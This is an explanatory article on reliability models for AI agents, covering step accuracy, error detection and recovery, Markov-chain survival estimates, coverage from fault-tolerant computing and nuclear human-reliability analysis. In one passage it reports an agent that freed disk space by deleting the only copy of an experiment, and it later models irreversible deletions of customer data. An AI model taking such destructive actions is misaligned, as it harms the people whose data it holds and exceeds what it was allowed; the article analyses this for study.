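# Reliability models for AI agents: step accuracy, error detection, recovery and failure severity

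## What steps, errors, failures and recovery mean

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that works through a task by taking actions and reading their results. Its reliability is the chance that it achieves the task's goal without breaking any constraints. For a task of two or three actions, that chance depends mostly on whether the model can do the work at all. Over dozens or hundreds of actions, some will go wrong, and the result then depends on whether anyone or anything notices the error, whether it is repaired, and how much damage remains if it isn't. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and computing have treated these as separate questions for decades. Researchers who study AI agents have recently adopted their terms, though not always with the same meanings.

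### A coding task, step by step

Older textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat, as *AI Agents That Matter* notes. Current usage is narrower. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the text the model receives, calls tools for it, tracks state, and schedules checks and retries. A harness can be as simple as a loop in which the model takes one action at a time, like the one Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes for a test of software repair.

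A model's pass rate depends partly on its harness. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in one harness and 45% in another. Each task comes with a written instruction, an isolated computer environment and a set of tests. A run passes only if the final state of the environment satisfies the tests.

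In one of their runs, the agent (GPT-5 in a harness called Terminus 2) had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records, and commit the pages to that history. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed, but the command printed nothing, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch, again got no output, and began on the site. Through step 22 it wrote pages into the wrong folder without getting an error message. At step 23 it ran the git command to collect the files for the commit and got an error that the folder was not a repository, and the run failed.

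A step is one cycle of this work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records each step as a thought, an action and an observation. In step 2 above, the thought was to find the repository before building anything, the action was the command, and the observation was blank. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is one attempt at the task from first step to last. The runs Rahman and colleagues collected average 28 steps for software repair and 33 for terminal work, and the longest reach 200.

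### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the known or supposed cause of an error.

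In the website run, the fault was a command that could fail silently, combined with the model's tendency to treat a lack of output as success. The error was the wrong working folder, and the model's mistaken assumption about it, from step 2 onward. The failure came at the end, when the tests found no committed site. For 21 steps the error was what Avižienis and colleagues call latent, because no message or signal indicated its presence.

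Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy in the system can stop an error from spreading, or the incorrect part of the state may never matter because nothing uses it or something overwrites it. A stray temporary file in the wrong folder would have been a harmless error. The chain also repeats from one level to the next, since a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. If a company's release process relies on the website agent, the agent's failure is a fault in that process.

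Writers on agents have changed the meaning of these terms somewhat. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic step, while Wang and colleagues keep the older sense of a deviation in state. Both senses are useful, because the agent took only one wrong step, at step 2, but the wrong folder persisted and a repair would have had to remove it. So an error is a wrong step or the wrong belief or state that it leaves behind. A run that carries an unrepaired error but has not yet failed is in a contaminated state. A failure is an unrepaired error that made the run miss its goal or break a constraint. The definition includes constraints because a benchmark can score a run as solved even when the agent breaks one. Rahman and colleagues describe such a run, in which an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment.

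Deciding which steps are wrong takes judgement. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. They also allow a later step to offset an error, so the third condition must mean that the task has left such a path but can still return to it. Read literally, it would rule out recovery. The first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues instead use hindsight to mark the "decisive error", the one that settled the outcome, which need not be the first. The two studies' figures for when runs go wrong are therefore not directly comparable.

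### Four quantities, and what reliability is not

Step accuracy, p, is how often a step in the chain is right, given that everything before it is right. The error rate, q, is 1 − p. The detection rate, d, is how often the agent, its environment or a checker notices an error when it has an opportunity to. The recovery rate, r, is how often a detected error is repaired. Severity is the size of the loss from an unrepaired error, including whether anyone can undo it.

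The website run went wrong on step accuracy, error detection and recovery. A step was wrong, the error went unnoticed for 21 steps, and no repair followed when git exposed it. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no return at step 6, but they mean only that they saw no recovery after it. The agent may well have been able to move the finished pages into the repository at step 23. Severity was low because the failure only wasted a run and misplaced some files.

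Reliability in this sense differs from capability, which is whether an agent can do a task at all. A single successful attempt mostly shows capability. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest, while a second has an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 50% on average, but on a task picked at random from the set, the first has a 50% chance of succeeding five times in a row and the second about 3%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second, because the second agent's failures don't depend on the task.

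Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They average (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of successful attempts at a task, so the first agent scores 1 and the second 0. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the score measures consistency rather than the chance of success. The researchers combined it with measures of how well agents withstand disturbances and predict their own failures, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

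### The simplest model

For that chance, the usual starting point is a model with no detection or recovery in it. A run has N steps, each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting through the first step is p, through the first two p × p, and through all of them

S_N = p^N

where S_N is the survival probability, the chance that no unrecovered failure has occurred by step N. It falls to one half when N = ln 2 / (−ln p), which for small error rates is about 0.69/q.

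| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Below one half from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | step 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% | step 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | step 693 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is more likely than not to have failed by step 69. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, it would need a step accuracy of about 99.9%. For the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, its error rate would have to be about ten times lower.

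Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this arithmetic into a well-known argument against autoregressive language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that every new token has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying inside it shrinks exponentially. He added that this assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". He kept that qualification when he showed the formula on slides at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and still concluded that "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." In April 2026 Brown University reported that he still regarded large language models as essentially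 a dead end, this time emphasizing the kinds of data they ignore.

The algebra is sound. Miranda (2026) concedes this in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but asks whether it describes any system that people run. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all outputs should have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Yet language models write coherent text over many pages, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises as an objection to LeCun. Either the true error rate is far below 1%, or something in the error-compounding model is wrong.

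### Three assumptions

The formula p^N requires that every step is necessary, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Miranda also lists a constant error rate, but this assumption matters little for a run of fixed length. If accuracy varies between steps, the probability of success is the product of the step accuracies, which equals p^N when p is their geometric mean. The assumption matters when someone extrapolates from short runs to long ones.

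Only some steps are necessary for a task to succeed. To build the website, the agent had to get into the right folder, but not every look at a file listing had to go well, and a badly worded draft that it later threw away would have done no harm. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues similarly that a few "key" tokens in a text carry most of the risk, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. With k key tokens among n, the chance of success is (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. If only 10 steps in 100 are risky, at 1% each, and the rest are safe, the run succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 carry that risk. Errors can also increase n. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so long runs not only allow more errors but are often caused by them.

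The independence assumption causes trouble mainly when people estimate p. In ten runs of the website task, each 23 steps long, nine might be clean. In the tenth, the agent enters the wrong folder at step 2, and every later step also counts as wrong. That makes 22 wrong steps out of 230, an error rate of 9.6%, which the formula turns into a survival probability of about 10%. The actual figure is 90%. The estimate is so far off because it counts one error and its 21 consequences as 22 independent errors. Using p as defined above, as accuracy given that everything earlier was right, avoids this problem because it excludes the steps after the first mistake.

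Real errors do cluster like this. In the software runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) recounts a result about such dependence from research on imitation learning (training a system to copy an expert) that predates language-model agents. The total error over T steps grows in proportion to T if mistakes do not lead to more mistakes, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to T². So dependence between errors can make the runs that contain errors much worse without changing the chance of an error-free run.

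The assumption that errors are never repaired fits agents least well. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still builds its theory on the premise that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Yet even a model without tools can reach a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, as a participant argued in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. An agent also gets new information from its environment after every step. If the website agent had printed the current folder at step 3, the output would have exposed its error while there was almost nothing to redo.

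Zhao and colleagues found at least one error, later recovered, in 71% of their successful runs. Under p^N, which requires every step to be right, that share would be zero. Only the error-free 29% of their 610 successes would have passed, roughly 177 of 1,794 runs, or one in ten, whereas one in three actually passed. The 71% is not a recovery rate, because it leaves out the failed runs and does not distinguish a mistyped command from a ruined plan. But it does mean that a reliability model should compound the rate of unrepaired errors, in the simplest case q(1 − dr), rather than q.

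## How the four quantities combine into a survival probability

An error reduces the chance of success only if it stays in the run long enough to do damage. How often that happens depends on the number of opportunities to catch it. The simplest model allows one opportunity, right after the wrong step. A more realistic model leaves the error in the run until it is repaired or the run fails.

### One chance per error

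With one chance, each step has four possible outcomes. The step is right, with probability p. The step is wrong, but the agent notices and repairs the error, with probability qdr. The agent notices the error and the repair doesn't work, with probability qd(1 − r). Or nobody notices, with probability q(1 − d). Only the last two outcomes leave an error behind, so the unrecovered-error rate is

h = q(1 − d) + qd(1 − r) = q(1 − dr)

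If every unrepaired error ruins the run, and h is the same at each step, the chance of surviving N steps is

S_N = (1 − h)^N

This is the earlier formula p^N with h in place of q. It leaves out false alarms, which slow the agent down and can lead it to try to repair work that was already correct.

| Step accuracy p | Detection d | Recovery r | h | Survival over 100 steps | Below one half from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
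| 0.99 | none | none | 0.0100 | 37% | step 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 47% | step 93 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0055 | 58% | step 126 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 61% | step 139 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0019 | 83% | step 365 |
| 0.999 | none | none | 0.0010 | 90% | step 693 |

If an agent notices half its errors and repairs half of those it notices, it repairs only a quarter of its errors, and its survival probability rises from 37% to just 47%. The detection and recovery rates multiply, so each limits how much the other can improve survival. With r at 0.5, even a perfect error detector can't raise survival above 61%, because half of the repairs still fail. The same cap applies to an agent that repairs every error it notices but notices only half of them.

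An agent that detects 90% of its errors and recovers from 90% of those it detects still does worse than one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none of them. To match the second agent, the first would need dr = 0.9, or about 95% for each rate if the two are equal.

Agents often detect an error without repairing it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by two multi-agent systems. In 29 of the runs, an agent, tool or checker flagged a problem, but no response fully removed it. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in a different form. The repair rate of zero in these 29 runs is not an estimate of r, because the study covered only failed runs and traced the fault that led to each failure, which left out the errors that agents repaired successfully.

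### Errors that linger

The website agent could have discovered its mistake at any of 21 steps by printing the current folder, so a model that allows only one chance to catch each error doesn't suit this case. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a Markov chain that fits it better. In their model, a run moves between three states (clean, contaminated and failed) with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

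| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | u | 1 − u − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A contaminated run is repaired with probability u and fails with probability b, and a failed run stays failed. (The paper writes r for u, but here r is the recovery rate.) If every step offers a fresh chance to notice the error and try a repair, u = dr.

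Suppose an error has just entered. The run may fail at the next step, or nothing may change and it fails at the step after that, and so on. The chance that failure comes before repair is the sum

b + (1 − u − b)b + (1 − u − b)²b + … = b/(u + b)

When q is small compared with u + b, the run is clean nearly all the time and errors arrive at a rate of about q per step. So

h ≈ qb/(u + b)

The approximation for h can be derived from the average time to failure. About 1/q clean steps pass before each error, and it takes an average of (u + b)/b errors to get a fatal one. The run therefore averages (u + b)/(qb) clean steps before it fails, which is exactly 1 divided by the approximate h. It also spends an average of 1/b steps contaminated, which the approximation ignores.

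Wang and colleagues illustrate the chain with q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and N = 100. They chose these values rather than measuring them on an agent. The table shows the chain's results for several repair rates.

| Repair rate u | Errors repaired before failure | Survival at step 100 | Clean at step 100 | Approximation (1 − h)^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
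| 0.10 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Raising u from 0 to 0.25 increases survival from about 0.11 to about 0.6 and the average time to failure from 53 steps to 220. The approximation understates survival because it counts a fatal error as a failure as soon as it occurs. In the chain, the error causes failure only later, after an average of 20 steps when there is no repair.

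Survival counts a contaminated run as alive. The website run was alive in that sense at step 22, but if it had stopped there, the tests would have found no committed site. The "clean" column is therefore a better estimate of the chance of success on tasks that end with a check of the final state.

When an error lingers before causing a failure, the agent can have more chances to repair it. With d = r = 0.5, an agent in the one-chance model repairs 25% of errors. If it instead gets a fresh chance at every step, u is 0.25, and with b = 0.05 it repairs 83% of errors before they cause a failure. Mediocre detection is good enough if errors do their damage slowly and each check is independent of the last.

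That independence is doubtful. An agent that overlooked a silent command at step 2 had the same blind spot at step 3. Suppose the agent can't detect a fifth of its errors and never repairs them, while the rest follow the chain with u = 0.25. The share of errors that end in failure is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6, or one third, which is twice the share without undetectable errors. Repairing the detectable errors faster can't reduce the share below a fifth.

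Recent measurements suggest a mixture of this kind. *When to Intervene* (2026) followed errors made by agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without outside help. They usually recognized an error about one step after making it. The median recovery took two steps, but the slowest took 78. In the three-state chain, a median of two steps means that at least 29% of ongoing contaminated spells end at each step. At that rate, the chance of a spell lasting 78 steps is below one in 100 billion. A single value of u therefore can't describe these agents, because they fixed some errors almost at once and were stuck with others for a long time.

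Substituting the 54.8% for dr in the one-chance formula gives h = 0.45q. This is probably too pessimistic, since some of the unrepaired errors may have been harmless.

### Rates that change

Both models hold their rates constant. Wang and colleagues also give a general form that doesn't:

S_N = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N)

where λ_t is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at step t for a run that has survived until then. This holds for any pattern of errors and repairs, because it only multiplies conditional probabilities. The constant-rate models are guesses about what the λs look like.

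There is evidence against the constant guess. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) found that average per-step accuracy on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. It concludes that the hazard rises within a run. That may well be true, but accuracy could also fall with q constant. If most errors stay in the run, the share of contaminated runs grows with every step, and graders will mark down later steps that depend on an earlier mistake. Even in the three-state chain, the hazard starts at zero, because a clean run can't fail in one step, and rises as contamination builds up.

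*Beyond pass@1* (2026) infers from the way success falls with task length that step errors are positively correlated, and states that the probability of failure therefore grows at least in proportion to εe^(ρT), where ε is the step failure rate, ρ the correlation and T the number of steps. This can't be right as a general result, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. The claim that correlation raises the probability of failure is also wrong if the average error rate stays the same, because correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none, as in the ten website runs. Correlation does harm through what happens after a first error, which the chain represents as a low u or a high b.

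### Where the formulas come from

Computer engineers have used the product dr since 1969, calling it coverage. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, at IBM, were analysing computers that switch in a spare module when the working one breaks. The switch-over can itself fail. They described the whole recovery with one number, the coverage factor c, which is the probability that the system survives a fault without irreparable damage.

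Suppose modules break at a rate λ and the spares never run out. Then only an uncovered fault can make the system fail, so the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λ(1 − c)t). This is the one-chance formula in continuous time, with c = dr. At a coverage of 0.9, even unlimited spares cut the failure rate only by a factor of ten. The same limit applies to retries, because an agent with unlimited retries still fails on the errors it doesn't notice.

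In the three-state chain, coverage is u/(u + b), the probability that repair happens before failure. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, compared several models, including Markov chains, that predict coverage from the recovery process instead of assuming a value for it. They included events that interfere with a recovery in progress. For an agent, a second mistake during a repair would be such an event.

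*A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) applies Markov chains to software. Cheung observed that a program with known errors can still give reliable service if a user's request doesn't run the defective parts, so his model combines each component's reliability with the probability that a request will use it. A component that fails one time in ten but runs in only one job in twenty spoils 0.5% of jobs. For the same reason, a reliability estimate for an agent should count only the steps a task depends on.

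*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies Cheung's approach to agents. It adds a success state to the chain, so a run can succeed as well as fail, and uses a result from Kemeny and Snell's textbook on such chains. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each of them before the run ends. For the three-state chain, where a run ends only by failing, this gives the same averages as above, (u + b)/(qb) clean steps and 1/b contaminated ones. The paper reports tests on simulated agent frameworks and leaves runs from the main public benchmarks for later work.

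The closest precedent is human reliability analysis, which estimates how often nuclear plant operators will make consequential mistakes. The standard reference is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, by Swain and Guttmann. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion volume by Bell and Swain (1983), sets out the calculation. A "recovery factor" is anything that gives an operator a second chance, such as an alarm or a later inspection. For a single task, the probability of an unrecovered error is the probability of the error multiplied by the probability that the recovery factor fails, or q(1 − dr).

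Their worked example is a control-room crew responding to a small leak of reactor coolant. The analysts listed 27 possible errors. They judged that 16 would not contribute to a system failure, set two aside for separate study and kept nine. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the nine gives a success probability of 0.918. One of these errors, failing to act when a water tank runs low, has a probability of 1.02%. An alarm also signals the low level, and they assume that with ten alarms sounding at once, an operator will fail to respond to any given one 5% of the time. The probability of making that error and not recovering from it is therefore 0.0102 × 0.05, or about 0.05%, which raises the overall success probability to 0.927.

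Bell and Swain also assumed that a second person's errors would depend on the first's. They estimated a 1.5% chance that an operator under stress would misread an improved version of a graph, and lowered it to 0.76% when a second operator was present. If the two operators' errors were independent, both would misread it only 0.02% of the time.

The precision of these figures is misleading. Most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and their uncertainty ranges rest on judgement. Bell and Swain's shortcut is still useful. They recommend leaving recovery out of the first pass, because this can only overstate the chance of failure. If an accident sequence looks unimportant even then, analysts don't need to estimate its recovery factors. An agent's developers could use p^N in the same way. A task with ten risky steps, each with a 0.1%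 chance of error, will survive 99% of the time without any repair, so measuring d and r for it would waste effort.

### Which quantity to improve

Cutting the error rate q by a given proportion reduces h at least as much as cutting the share of errors that go undetected by the same proportion. Halving q halves h, but halving the undetected share reduces h by less than half unless every repair succeeds, because some of the newly detected errors will go unrepaired.

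Developers rarely get to choose between equal proportional cuts, though. A more useful comparison is between preventing a share φ of all errors and raising the detection rate by an amount Δ. Prevention multiplies h by (1 − φ), and better detection lowers it by qrΔ. So prevention wins when

φ > rΔ/(1 − dr)

For an increase in the recovery rate, d replaces r in the numerator. The table shows how large a cut in the error rate would match a ten-percentage-point increase in detection or recovery.

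| Current d | Current r | Cut in q that matches +0.1 in d | Cut in q that matches +0.1 in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 47% | 47% |

If an agent is bad at repairs, its developers should improve its accuracy first. With d at 0.5 and r at 0.1, raising detection by ten points helps only about as much as cutting the error rate by 1%, which at p = 0.99 means going from 0.99 to 0.9901. As detection and recovery improve, each further point removes a larger share of the remaining unrecovered errors. When both are at 0.9, raising either by ten points helps nearly as much as halving the error rate, although no real detector or repair procedure is perfect, as this would require. Adding a point to whichever of detection and recovery is lower helps more than adding it to the other.

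In the nuclear example, better accuracy raised success more than a near-perfect recovery factor did because it was applied to more probable errors. The alarm caught 95% of the cases it applied to, but the error involved had a probability of only 1%, so overall success rose by just 0.9 percentage points. Bell and Swain then tried making two of the larger errors less likely. Replacing a chart recorder with a digital meter raised success from 0.9275 to 0.9396, redesigning a hard-to-read graph raised it to 0.9452, and both changes together raised it to 0.9576. The graph redesign cut the probability of its error by only 71%, but that probability was 2.6% to begin with.

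Wang and colleagues conclude from their chain that long-run survival "depends mainly on the detection-driven recovery rate". The example doesn't establish that, because it varies only the repair rate. Leaving u at zero and cutting q from 0.03 to 0.005 would raise survival from 0.11 to 0.67, slightly more than raising u to 0.25 does. Under the approximation h ≈ q/(1 + u/b), doubling u never lowers h more than halving q does, and it barely changes h when u is far below b. The reason to work on repair is that u may have much more room to improve. An agent that almost never repairs its errors could perhaps raise u twenty-fold with a simple habit, such as printing the current folder after each move, whereas a twenty-fold cut in q would take a much better model.

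That expression depends only on the ratio u/b, so halving b has the same effect as doubling u. A developer can reduce b without making the agent better at noticing mistakes, for example by having it work on a copy of the files and publish the result at the end.

Unlike prevention, repair also adds steps to a task, and agents make errors during those steps too. If an agent makes errors at a rate of q per step and repairs each one in t steps, a task of N steps grows to N/(1 − qt) steps on average. At an error rate of 1% and ten steps per repair, the task becomes 11% longer. At 5% and twenty steps, each repair produces one new error on average, and the agent never catches up. The median recovery of two steps in *When to Intervene* suggests that most agents are far from this point, but the formula depends on the mean, which a few recoveries of 50 or more steps could raise considerably.

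Some errors cannot be repaired. If the agent emails the wrong customer, r is zero for that error, so h equals q and detecting it afterwards does not lower h. Only a more accurate agent or a check before the action reduces the risk.

### From survival to expected loss

A survival probability treats all failures alike. To compare agents whose failures differ in cost, multiply the probability of failure by the mean severity M of the failures that occur:

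expected loss = (1 − S_N) × M

Improving one of the two factors can make the other worse. Suppose an agent works through 100 steps and makes two kinds of error. Ordinary errors occur at 0.9% of steps. The agent repairs 80% of them, and an unrepaired one wastes the run, which has a severity of 1. Irreversible errors, such as deleting a customer's only copy of some data, occur at 0.1% of steps and have a severity of 100. The first failure of either kind ends the run.

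The unrecovered-error rate is 0.18% for ordinary errors and 0.1% for irreversible ones, 0.28% in total, so the agent survives 76% of runs. About 16% of runs end in a minor failure and 9% in a severe one, which gives an expected loss of 8.9 per run.

Now suppose the agent learns to repair every ordinary error. Survival rises to 90%, but the expected loss also rises, to 9.5. Runs that an ordinary failure used to stop at step 30 or 40 now continue, and the agent could delete the data at any further step. Mean severity rises from 36 to 100 because every remaining failure is irreversible. Halving the rate of irreversible errors instead would have raised survival only to 79%, but it would have lowered the expected loss to 4.6.

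## Step accuracy and how the failure rate changes during a run

The survival formulas assume that step accuracy, p, is known and constant throughout a run. Researchers who measure accuracy within runs mostly find that it falls as a run goes on, while those who compare short tasks with long ones find that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Both results can be true of the same agent because the two groups of researchers measure progress on different scales and follow different sets of runs.

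### What counts as a step

Suppose an agent has to write five files, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If it writes each file with a separate command, it takes five steps at p = 0.99. If it writes all five with one command, it takes one step at p = 0.951. The chance of five correct files is 95.1% either way, but comparing only the values of p would make the agent seem more accurate when it uses separate commands. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) avoids this confusion by distinguishing a turn, which is one interaction with the model, from the steps the model carries out within it.

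Counting an agent's own actions also makes a task seem longer when the agent performs badly. An agent may take 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need, and puts this at eight for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200. This gives every agent the same N for a given task. But a success rate per required action already includes the agent's retries, so it corresponds to 1 − h rather than to p.

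Studies also differ on which steps can count as errors. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, for example, an agent can't make an error just by reading a file. If half the steps in a run are reads and 3% of all steps are wrong, the error rate among the other steps is 6%. An agent that reads more files before it acts will therefore seem more accurate per step, even if its decisions are no better.

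### Error rates after correct and wrong steps

A simple average over all steps understates p, because it includes steps that follow an error. Rahman and colleagues measured the error rate separately after correct and wrong steps.

The researchers analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench (which they call computer use), 565 from SWE-bench (software repairs) and 102 from BixBench (bioinformatics analyses). They took the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs from existing collections and produced the BixBench runs themselves. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs, with 44,341 steps in total, as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

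The annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (Cohen's kappa of 0.77) and where the first one was (0.73). A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores don't cover the labels on later steps, which the researchers took from the existing collections, checked and standardized. The results below leave out the science runs because they have no such labels.

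| Domain | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Implied average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% |

The last column is the share of steps that would be wrong in a long run if each step depended only on the one before it. The choice of error rate strongly affects p^N. Over 28 steps, the average length of the software runs, the chance of no wrong steps is 43% at an error rate of 3.0% and 25% at 4.8%.

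Even 3.0% is probably too high for q. The "after a correct step" column includes some runs with an earlier, uncorrected error. For example, an agent might choose the wrong folder and then write a good page in it. Such runs are presumably more likely to go wrong again.

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because it could also arise if some runs are much harder than others. Suppose the agent gets 1% of steps wrong in 92% of runs and half of them wrong in the other 8%, and that steps within each run are independent. Pooling these runs gives an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, almost exactly the measured figures. In this example, the rate is higher after a wrong step only because that step probably came from one of the hard runs.

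Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that errors cause further errors. They asked AI models to classify each mistake as a fresh fault or a consequence of an earlier mistake. The share of fresh faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and repeated actions were mostly consequences, while about 70% of reasoning mistakes were fresh. But two AI judges agreed only moderately on this distinction, with a kappa of 0.64, and a judge that reads a whole run may label one mistake a consequence of another when the difficulty of the task caused both.

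Many failures don't fit a model built on first mistakes. In about 43% of failed runs, the researchers found no single turning point, and the failure built up over several weak decisions.

### A test with planted errors

To find out whether errors cause more errors, a researcher has to keep the task and the model the same and change only the history. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that is easy to score. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to keep repeating these steps correctly, without outside knowledge or planning.

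All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

The researchers then rewrote the history of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy dropped further with more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

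The result is more convincing because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Every turn marked wrong therefore contained a new mistake.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected by the earlier mistakes. Most current agents run on thinking models, which limits how much self-conditioning can explain about them. Much of the persistence in TRAVERSE probably has other causes, such as unusually hard tasks and contaminated states, as when an agent is in the wrong folder and its next command goes to the wrong place however carefully it reasons.

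### Accuracy early and late in a run

Persistent errors may also explain why *How Fast Do Agents Rot* found that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The study tested nine models, mostly released in 2024, on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. A program checked every answer, so the scores don't depend on human or AI judgement. Every run contributes to both thirds, so a different mix of tasks can't explain the fall.

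The length of the text doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The study gave models the same operations with either their full history or a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history as the number of operations grew, whereas shortening should have helped if text length were the problem. But it also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The result is compatible with what Sinha and colleagues found. A long history may reduce a model's accuracy somewhat, but less than losing the history does.

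On the chain-of-links task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. At a constant error rate, 87% for eight links would imply 76% for 16, so the error rate seems to have been much higher in the second half of the chain than in the first. Other models' results are too erratic to support a general rule. For example, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four links but 33% with 16.

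The study's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. It starts from an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projections level off as an average over many different models and tasks would, so they may be such an average. This kind of averaging greatly affects measurements on real tasks.

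### Success on longer tasks

Most benchmarks record only whether a run succeeded, so researchers often study the failure rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. *Beyond pass@1*, for example, tested ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 396 tasks, sorted by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
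| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Its baseline assumes that tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third four times as long. It gives two examples of models that did worse than this baseline. One is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks. Its predicted success rate on the third group was 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it solved only 22%.

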